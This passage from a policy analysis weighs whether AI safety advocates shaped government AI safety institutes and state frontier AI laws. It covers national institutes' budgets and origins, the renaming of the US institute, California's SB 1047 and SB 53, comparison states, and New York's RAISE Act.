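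| Singapore | Announced late 2023, opened May 2024 | Not found | Joint tests with Britain; no early access to Mythos | Not found |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Not found | No early access to Mythos | Slight |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years; staff not found | No early access to Mythos | Eminent researchers, few campaigners |
| France | January 2025 | Not found | No early access to Mythos | Slight but growing |
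| India | Early 2025 | Not found | No early access to Mythos | Not found |
| Germany | After November 2024 | Not found | No early access to Mythos | Not found |
| Australia | Early 2026 | Not found | No early access to Mythos | Small but organized campaign |

"Not found" does not mean zero. Japan, for instance, may have advocates whom nobody has counted in English.

None of the ten institutes is known to have legal power over developers. The British one cannot impose decisions on companies, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out. Legal power and technical skill do not always go together. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the British institute with the European Commission's AI Office in March 2025. The institute had evaluated 16 models. The AI Office could investigate companies for breaking the rules, but it had evaluated no models and was still looking for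 a lead scientific adviser. A year later the British institute had evaluated more than 30 models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the department then responsible for it.

Some institutes are hard to measure because they are mostly networks. France's INESIA joins the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a state unit that analyzes digital platforms. Its headcount could be close to zero if one counts only its own employees, or in the thousands if one counts everyone at its member bodies. Indian officials likewise planned an institute that would work virtually across existing institutions.

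### Existence and date

Having an institute is no longer much evidence of AI safety advocacy in a country. Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and CEPA reports that Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes too. Few people would name these countries as centers of AI safety campaigning. The table cannot show whether the presence of advocates makes a country more likely to found an institute, because it includes only countries that founded one.

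The order in which countries founded their institutes matches the presence of advocates only at the start. Britain and the United States had the most AI safety organizations in 2023, and they founded the first two institutes within days of each other. But South Korea, where advocates had only a slight presence, opened its institute more than a year before Australia, which had an organized campaign.

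The summit calendar fits the institutes' dates better than advocacy does. Britain announced its institute at the summit it hosted. South Korea hosted the next summit and opened its institute six months later. France announced INESIA ten days before its summit in Paris, and India, which co-chaired that summit and hosted the following one, announced its institute at about the same time. A government hosting an AI safety summit has an obvious reason to want its own institute. Advocates in Britain may still have influenced the decision to hold a summit there, but the summits explain the later dates without them.

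### Budgets

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a larger figure of £360 million, which is probably a total for several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at the current rate.

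Congress gave the American institute $10 million in fiscal 2026 and the same in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Published comparisons of the two budgets seem to disagree. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives Britain almost six times the American funding. The difference is a $10 million loan, spread over two years, which Transformer includes. At the exchange rate The New York Times uses, £66 million is about $88 million:

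88 / 10 = 8.8 without the loan, and 88 / 15 ≈ 5.9 with it.

The American economy is about seven times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends roughly sixty times as much relative to its economy, excluding the loan.

The number of advocates cannot explain this gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of many groups in Washington, probably has twice as much to spend each year as Congress gives the institute. The way each country decides on spending is a better explanation, because a British prime minister with a majority can fund a new body almost at will, whereas the American institute depends on Congress.

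By 2026 many people in Washington agreed that the institute needed more money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to establish it in law, thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. The senior Democrat on his committee supported that figure, and President Trump's science adviser agreed that more resources would help. The bill provides only $20 million because, according to Transformer, a House rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. In Kitschelt's terms this is a weak state, where people find it hard to act even when they agree. Advocates may have helped to create the agreement, but that influence would not show up in a comparison of budgets.

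### Early access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) presents this access as a sign of how much others trust the institute. Cavanaugh is close to the subject, having been a summer fellow at GovAI, but The New York Times and CEPA also report that the institute had access.

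Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its success came from "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". British advocates are most likely to have helped with attracting talent. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Recruiting on those terms is easier in a city where many researchers already think the work is important.

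But the American institute also recruited from this community. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. Transformer, whose main funder also pays for AI safety work, reports that the institute is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. Yet the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American one found. The American institute may have found flaws and reported them privately. If the contrast is real, it suggests that skilled people achieve less without money and political support.

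Access also depends on decisions that a country's own advocates have little influence over. In April, Anthropic chose who would get access. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. A researcher who measured success by access would partly be measuring a government's standing with Anthropic and Washington.

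### Canada

Two of the most famous scientists who warn about advanced AI live in Canada, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. Few Canadian organizations lobby on such warnings, and those that do, such as AI Governance and Safety Canada, are small. If eminent scientists could influence a government on their own, we would expect Canada to have acted early and spent heavily.

Canada acted early on legislation, but probably not because of warnings like Geoffrey Hinton's. The government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and almost a year before Hinton left Google and began to speak publicly about the danger. The bill mainly concerned harmful and biased uses of AI. It died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament during a political crisis. A voluntary code for developers of generative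 AI, introduced in September 2023, remained in place.

Trudeau promised Canada's safety institute in April 2024, with C$50 million over five years. This was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. The institute's yearly funding is less than a tenth of the British institute's. Canada had been promoting its AI industry since 2017, and the package looks like a continuation of that policy with a safety institute added.

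The summits may also have influenced the Canadian institute. Trudeau promised it five months after Canada attended the Bletchley summit. The agreement in Seoul to form a network of institutes came a month after his promise, so it cannot have prompted it. But the institute opened eight days before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco, so the meeting may well have determined the opening date.

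Bengio and Hinton may still have had influence in Canada, where the 2% might have been nothing without them. But much of Bengio's policy work has benefited other governments. He sits on the British institute's advisory board and chairs the International AI Safety Report, for which the British institute brought together more than 100 experts. Canadian money has also supported the British institute's work. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supports the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. A researcher who counts experts by where they live would therefore overstate how much expertise is available to influence policy in Canada and understate it for Britain.

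### Australia

Before the Australian election of May 2025, Good Ancestors, a small charity, and the campaign Australians for AI Safety asked the parties for a safety institute and an AI act. The government had already moved toward both. It joined the Seoul agreement in May 2024 and proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI later that year. The Australian Academy of Science supported the guardrails and a general AI act, according to its *To make AI work for Australia's interests*.

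The campaign got the institute but not the act. The Australian government announced the institute in November 2025, and it opened early in 2026. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and left out the mandatory guardrails. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, report that the government then abandoned its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts.

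The campaign could plausibly have affected the timing, since the Seoul commitment had gone unfulfilled for eighteen months. But so could a 2025 visit to Australian government leaders by Jade Leung of the British institute. Olivia Shen, who helped organize the visit, works at the United States Studies Centre, a foreign policy think tank that a list of AI safety organizations would probably omit. The New York Times mentions the visit just before the opening of the Australian institute, which suggests a connection but does not establish one. Australia was also among the last founding members of the network to open an institute, which was itself a reason to hurry.

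The guardrails had stronger opponents than the institute did. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them. An institute costs little and binds no company, so the government could grant the campaign's request for one while refusing the guardrails, which business disliked. Labour did much the same in Britain.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI, a single national framework and new standards. A month earlier, American export controls had cut off Australian researchers and companies from the most advanced models. The academy cited this loss of access to argue that Australia needs its own AI capability. The export controls may therefore have done more than the domestic campaign to prompt the new office.

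### The American institute under Biden and Trump

Comparing one country at two dates avoids some of the difficulties of comparing two countries. The United States had the same constitution and leading laboratories, and largely the same advocates, in 2025 as in 2024, but a different party held the presidency.

President Biden's administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. Its tasks were to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, though the institute had never had the power to enforce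 them.

In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the institute's name changed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the institute's present mandate. The institute still arranges voluntary tests, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Few safety advocates would have requested another of its tasks, which is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

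The mandate changed soon after the presidency did, which is fairly good evidence that control of the executive mattered. The advocates were still active. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a much larger "CAISI+" with its own secure computing facilities. The appropriation, however, was $10 million both under Biden in fiscal 2024 and under Trump in fiscal 2026, and the loan then added to it.

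The US institute's new name is weaker evidence about the effect of party control than it seems. Britain's Labour government had removed "safety" from its own institute's name four months before Lutnick did. Britain's government had moved to the left and America's to the right, so a change in the international mood, or a British wish to please Washington, explains the two renamings better than party does.

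The institute's survival is also hard to interpret, because advocates and the largest laboratory both wanted it, and the outcome does not show whose support mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the response of Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie argued that the institute's core mission continued and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Companies had their own reasons to keep the institute, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve its role when it came under pressure in 2026, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

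Much of what happened to the institute in 2026 was unrelated to a change of party. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. In May officials told the institute to take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June they told it to stop publishing its assessments. Burns's successor resigned in July. By November the institute still had no permanent director, and its officials were reporting informally to the White House.

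These events reflect a struggle within one administration. The national cyber director and the treasury secretary wanted security to play a larger part in testing, while other advisers feared that testing would slow the industry. Mythos had made the subject urgent for all of them. Party control helps explain the institute's mandate, but it does not explain why the institute had a worse year in 2026 than in 2025, since the same party held the White House in both years. Burns's removal also suggests that ties to a safety-minded laboratory can be a disadvantage when the government dislikes that laboratory.

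### Ten institutes are fewer than ten cases

Governments did not found their institutes independently. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of institutes, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Several of them, including South Korea, Australia and Italy, did not yet have an institute, so by signing they in effect promised to designate an existing body or create one.

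Britain then encouraged other countries to learn from its example. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries were "extremely interested" in what its institute had learned, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain planned to use the institutes' July meeting to publish its best practice on testing models. It also gives away its testing software.

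A formula from survey statistics shows how much this reduces the evidence. If *n* cases are all correlated with one another to the same degree *r*, they contain about as much information about an average as this many independent cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For ten institutes, the effective sample size is about 5 (10 / 1.9) if the correlation is 0.1 and less than 2 (10 / 5.5) if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the Seoul agreement and the institutes' shared methods make a low value hard to believe.

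Copying can make British advocates look less important than they were, as in the example of places A and B. Suppose Britain scores 8 out of 10 for its institute's technical capacity and another country scores 3. If 2 of those 3 points came from copying Britain, the gap without copying would have been 7 instead of 5.

The network can also have the opposite effect. Britain shares findings with allied governments, so a Canadian or Australian finance minister may see little point in paying to repeat the same tests. If the other country would have built 2 more points of capacity without Britain's work, it would have scored 5, and the gap would have been only 3. The comparison would then overstate the influence of British advocates, because Britain's large institute is one reason the others stayed small.

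The two effects can occur in the same country, and the scores alone cannot show which is larger. Budget papers might show this if they record whether officials asked for an institute because Britain had one, or settled for a small one because Britain's was already doing the tests.

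## California compared with Washington, Massachusetts and Texas

California has most of the leading AI laboratories and many AI safety organizations, and Democrats hold its governorship and both chambers of its legislature. Any of these three features could explain why the state has a frontier AI law, so researchers cannot tell from the law alone what the advocates contributed. They can still compare California with itself, because the same governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed another in 2025. They can also compare it with states that share only some of these features.

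### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside organizations can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and then lobby for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that wrote the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI; Encode Justice, which began as a youth movement on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly against concentrated economic power.

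The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that an early version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to perform as well. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that could not rule these out had to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The penalty was up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

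In April 2024 the committee listed 41 supporters and 9 opponents. The supporters included many AI safety organizations, such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, along with student groups and small startups. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and trade associations that represent the largest technology companies. OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, all critics of the bill, later registered lobbyists to work on it, according to Fortune (2024). The number of organizations on each side was therefore a poor guide to which side had more power.

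Wiener weakened the bill in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes the changes. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and it limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. It also removed a proposed state regulator and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model. Anthropic, which had suggested several of the amendments, became more favorable to the bill. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) still called it "fundamentally flawed" a week after the amendments.

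Opposition in the Senate grew after the bill was weakened. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the Senate passed the stricter version by 32 votes to 1 in May and approved the weaker one by 30 to 9 in August. The Assembly passed the weaker version by 48 to 16. If senators had judged only the duties in the bill, opposition should have fallen. The summer's lobbying is a likely reason that it rose, although some senators may have looked at the bill more closely once it became famous.

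Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and how they were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

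Party control does not explain the veto, because Democrats wrote and passed the bill and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Kohler (2025) notes in *Technology Federalism*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the bill split policymakers in a state controlled by one party. Several prominent California Democrats in Congress had also criticized it. Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in each chamber, but the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the two-thirds needed to override the governor.

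### From veto to signature

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, Newsom recruited experts to advise the state on AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, led the group. The group's report the following year recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

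Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was at first much smaller. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* lists no opposition received in time for its hearing, and the Senate passed that version by 37 to 0 in May 2025 (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Wiener added duties for developers only after that vote, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice and again a sponsor, said in July that the new provisions drew on the governor's expert group. When the bill returned to the Senate in September, it passed by 29 to 8. The senators and sponsors were the same as in May, so the new duties are the most obvious reason for the eight no votes.

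SB 53 left out most of what companies had disliked in SB 1047, including requirements to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down and to hire an auditor. Large developers must instead publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic (2025), they must also publish a risk summary before releasing a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The computing threshold is still 10²⁶ operations, and the most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Bloomberg Law, *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements*, 2025).

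Late amendments weakened the bill further before the final vote. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new maximum was a tenth of what SB 1047 had originally proposed for a first violation involving a $100 million model. An annual audit by an outside firm had already been dropped from an earlier draft. These changes were all defeats for the sponsors, at least if they wanted the stronger terms. They show more about the limits of the advocates' influence than the bill's passage shows about its extent.

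Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. SB 53's third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, another group concerned with severe AI risks. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, as KQED reported, but did so only on 8 September, five days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, according to the news report *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025).

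Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a response to the expert report and a way to fill the gap left by the federal government. Both reasons match conditions he had set in his veto message. President Trump had since revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, so Newsom could no longer expect federal safety rules to make a state law unnecessary.

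However, Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, also applies to SB 53. The new law's revenue threshold exempts small companies from even more of its duties. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a trade association for computer and internet companies, makes the same criticism of SB 53. Since Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, this objection was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. The cost to companies seems a better explanation, along with the fact that he had commissioned the report behind SB 53 and could treat its ideas as his own.

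AI safety advocates had a strong organized presence in both years, so their presence cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. Between the two decisions, the proposed duties, the companies' attitude and federal policy all changed, and an expert report was published. Two decisions are too few to show which of these changes mattered. Advocates could still have been necessary for either bill to exist. The veto of SB 1047 led directly to the expert group whose report gave SB 53 most of its content. If the sponsors were essential to SB 1047, they deserve some credit for SB 53 even though the first bill was vetoed. But Wiener represents San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, and he might well have proposed some AI bill without any sponsor.

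### The auditing laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary system in which independent verification organizations assess AI models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards of independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bills. Neither is a frontier AI law as defined here, because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 regulates auditors.

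These two laws support a rival explanation of the Californian record, which is that AI bills become law when they suit the industry.

| Bill | What it required of frontier developers | Position of leading laboratories | Final votes (Assembly; Senate) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Reasonable care against catastrophic harm, testing, ability to shut down, audits | OpenAI critical; Anthropic more favorable after amendments | 48–16; 30–9 | Vetoed |
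| SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI and Meta not publicly opposed | 59–7; 29–8 | Signed |
| SB 813 (2026) | Nothing; assessments are voluntary | OpenAI and Anthropic in favor | 67–6; 39–0 | Signed |
| AB 1405 (2026) | No duty to be audited; auditors can register | OpenAI and Anthropic in favor | Not found | Signed |

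The votes for SB 53 and SB 813 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* and *CA SB813*. The more the laboratories liked a bill, the more easily it passed. But the bills also became less demanding from one year to the next, and a mild bill attracts both companies and undecided legislators. Because support and mildness rose together across the four bills, we can't tell from them whether the companies' approval itself mattered.

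OpenAI announced its support in the hours before Newsom signed, ten days after both chambers had voted. Its support therefore cannot explain the votes, and the company may have been joining a side that had already won. Anthropic announced its support the month before the signing, early enough to have influenced some legislators.

"Industry" also covers companies that disagreed with each other. The trade association TechNet opposed SB 813 because developers would face a growing patchwork of state standards, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Both had earlier signed a letter against AB 1405, arguing that auditors first needed common standards, credentials and oversight. SB 813 was meant to supply some of these, but both groups still objected. Trade associations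 also failed to stop SB 53 and a 2025 law requiring safeguards in companion chatbots. The evidence better fits the narrower explanation that the few leading laboratories can block costly duties on themselves but trade associations cannot stop every AI law.

Even the explanation that laws pass when they suit the industry may be becoming hard to test. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory testing of the most capable models by outside experts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported an Illinois bill requiring audits. If the laboratories now want binding rules, that explanation fits strict laws as well as weak ones, and so would fit almost any law that passed.

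Advocates had a smaller part in SB 813 than in Wiener's bills, although its sponsor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Encode and the Secure AI Project would support SB 813 only with amendments. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some members of the bill's proposed commission, and Sen. Jerry McNerney agreed to give each chamber one appointment. This is unusually direct evidence that an advocacy organization changed a bill's text. But McNerney's office wrote in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the Government Operations Agency will direct the system, and did not mention a commission. Gizmodo still described one when Newsom signed the bill. If legislators removed the commission in August, they also removed the change Encode had won.

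### What laboratories do to a state's politics

In the veto message, Newsom wrote that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later, his office cited the same figure when celebrating the signing of SB 53. Industry location is a confounder, and in California it pushes policy both toward and away from regulation.

Having AI laboratories in a state makes regulation easier. They bring expertise, and Newsom could recruit two of the three leaders of his expert group from Stanford and Berkeley, which train many of the companies' researchers. Their employees also speak out. More than 100 current and former staff of leading laboratories urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. When he signed the 2026 bills, reporters were asking him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of AI. The warning came too late to affect the legislature's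 votes, but it may have made signing more attractive. A state also has a stronger claim to regulate companies that are headquartered there. Fortune (2025) suggests that California may set the standard for everyone by regulating companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at home.

The same companies can make regulation harder. They hire lobbyists in Sacramento and can threaten to leave, or let others worry that they will. After the 2024 veto, CalChamber said that SB 1047 would have put California's place as a global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom opposing rules that might drive startups out of the state, but did not mention SB 53.

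Which effect is stronger probably depends on the bill. Suppose that having the laboratories raises the chance of any frontier AI law by 20 percentage points, through expertise, employees and jurisdiction, but their lobbying lowers the chance of a disclosure law by 5 points and of a liability law by 25. The net effect is +15 points for the disclosure law and −5 for the liability law. A researcher who averaged the two would report +5, and using that figure to correct for industry location would give advocates too much credit for the disclosure law and too little for the liability law.

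Anthropic is hard to classify as either industry or safety advocate. Its founders left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety, and many of its employees share the advocates' fears. Its endorsement of SB 53 counts as industry support, but California's AI safety community helped create the company. Without that community, SB 53 might not have had the support of any large laboratory. A researcher who holds the laboratories' positions constant would therefore leave this part of the advocates' influence out of the estimate, just as controlling for international agreements left out part of what feminist movements achieved.

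### What the three states hold constant

No state combines California's laboratories and party control with few advocates, so California has no good comparison state. Washington, Massachusetts and Texas each match California on some features, which lets researchers test whether those features are enough to produce a frontier AI law.

| State | Shares with California | Has less of | Frontier AI law by December 2026 | Examples of other AI rules |
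|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Democratic control, large technology employers | Leading laboratories, AI safety organizations | None known | Penalties for malicious use of forged digital likenesses (2025) |
| Massachusetts | Democratic control, research expertise, some AI safety organizations | Leading laboratories | None known | Ban on sharing explicit deepfakes without consent (2024) |
| Texas | Large technology economy | Democratic control, leading laboratories, AI safety organizations | None known | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) |

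"None known" means that no frontier bill has been found, but one may exist. Far more people follow AI bills in Sacramento than in Olympia or Boston, and a bill that never left committee could easily go unnoticed.

Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in Washington, and Democrats have controlled the state's government since 2018. The state's best-known AI bills concern particular uses of the technology. Kohler describes a 2024 bill that would have required employers to tell workers when they began evaluating them with AI, and barred employers from copying a worker's voice or likeness without consent. No frontier AI bill in Washington is known to have come close to passing. If none has, Democratic control and large technology employers are not enough to produce a frontier AI law. This is consistent with the view that advocates matter, but equally consistent with the view that a state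 needs several leading laboratories before frontier AI seems urgent.

Massachusetts is the more useful comparison because it has advocates. Harvard and MIT both have AI safety groups, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative trains researchers. In 2025 Senator Barry Finegold introduced S. 37, a bill that borrowed much of SB 1047's approach, but it is not known to have become law. The state created a task force of officials, companies, unions and academics to study AI, and it funded efforts to attract the industry. So research expertise, Democratic control and some advocates were apparently not enough to pass such a bill either. But these advocates were mostly students and researchers, not lobbyists, and no coalition as large as the one behind SB 1047 worked on the Massachusetts bill.

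Some of the Massachusetts groups worked on California's bill instead. MIT AI Alignment, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative are all on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of SB 1047 supporters. This spillover makes California's own advocates look more influential than they were. Advocates had good reason to concentrate on California, because once a company has published its safety framework to satisfy that state, people in Massachusetts can read it too, and Massachusetts has less to gain from a similar law.

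Texas has the second-largest share of American job postings in AI, after California, and Republicans control its government. In 2025 it passed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which shows that Republican control does not rule out AI legislation. Among other things, the act forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. An earlier draft would have imposed much wider duties on companies that used AI for important decisions about people. The act applies to AI of any size and does not require developers to assess catastrophic risks, so it is not a frontier AI law.

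Comparing Texas with California cannot show why Texas has no frontier AI law, because the two states differ in governing party, AI laboratories and advocates all at once. Texas also had little opportunity to pass one, since its legislature normally meets for 140 days every second year, while California's sits for most of every year. By December 2026, Texas legislators had not had a regular session in which to copy California's SB 53, because their 2025 session ended in June, before SB 53 passed, and the next begins in January 2027.

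The three states therefore change the estimate of advocates' influence very little. The illustrative figures used for countries assume that, if advocates matter, the chance of a law is 30% where they have a strong presence and 10% where they do not. If advocates do not matter, the chance is 20% everywhere. If Massachusetts is counted as having a strong presence and the other two as lacking one, the chance that none of the three passes a law is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567 if advocates matter and 0.8³ = 0.512 if they do not. A 50% belief that advocates matter therefore rises to 53%. Adding California's success raises it to 62%, but this treats the success as evidence of advocates' influence without allowing for the laboratories, which are the reason for making the comparison.

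### A weighted combination of states

When no single place is a good match, researchers can build one from several. The method is called synthetic control. It gives each comparison state a weight, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the weights so that the mixture resembles the state being studied before the change of interest:

estimated effect = California's outcome − (w₁ × outcome in state 1 + w₂ × outcome in state 2 + …).

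Economists have used this method to estimate how much a tobacco-control program that California approved in 1988 reduced smoking. It suited that question because every state had decades of annual cigarette sales figures, and California's figures before the program were not extreme, so a combination of other states could match them closely.

California has a much larger share of American AI job postings than any other state. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited by the California Governor's Office, it had 15.7% of the total in 2024, while Texas had 8.8% and New York had 5.8%. A weighted average of other states therefore can't exceed 8.8%, and reaches it only if Texas gets all the weight. An equal mix of Texas and New York has 7.3%, less than half of California's share, and only half its weight is on a Democratic state.

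Adjusting for population narrows this gap. California has about 11.6% of the country's people and Texas about 9.2%, so California's share of job postings is about 1.35 times its share of the population, and Texas's is about 0.96 times. A small state with many technology jobs, such as Washington or Massachusetts, might match California on that measure. But SB 1047 and SB 53 concerned the few companies that train frontier models, and California is the only state where several of them have their headquarters, which adjusting for population doesn't change.

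Past policy cannot help choose the weights. No state had a frontier AI law before 2024, so every state scored zero every year, and any mixture of states matches California's record perfectly. Synthetic control is credible when the mixture follows the real place's ups and downs for many years, but these scores never changed. Scoring AI bills of every kind would provide some history, but a state's record on deepfakes may predict little about how it treats companies like OpenAI.

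A researcher would also have to choose a date when the advocates' presence began. The tobacco program had a known start date, but California's AI safety organizations grew over about two decades, alongside the laboratories and sometimes with the same donors and staff. Even a mixture of states that matched California's laboratories and politics would therefore have to come from places where laboratories grew without an AI safety community around them. Without such states, the estimate would combine the advocates' effect with the effects of everything else about California, including its laboratories, universities and politicians.

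## New York, Illinois and the states where similar bills failed

New York and Illinois both have frontier AI laws, although none of the leading American AI laboratories has its headquarters in either state. This makes industry location a weaker alternative to advocates' influence as an explanation for such laws. But the two states add new evidence only to the extent that they decided independently of California. A fair comparison must also include the states where advocates campaigned for a similar bill and lost.

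### The RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in early 2025, a few months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Bores, a former software engineer, was reworking the California bill. "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," he told Government Technology. National groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, supported his bill, as did Hinton and Bengio, but no organization based in New York is known to have written it. Bores seems to have acted on his own initiative, though he started from a text that California's AI safety organizations had helped to write.

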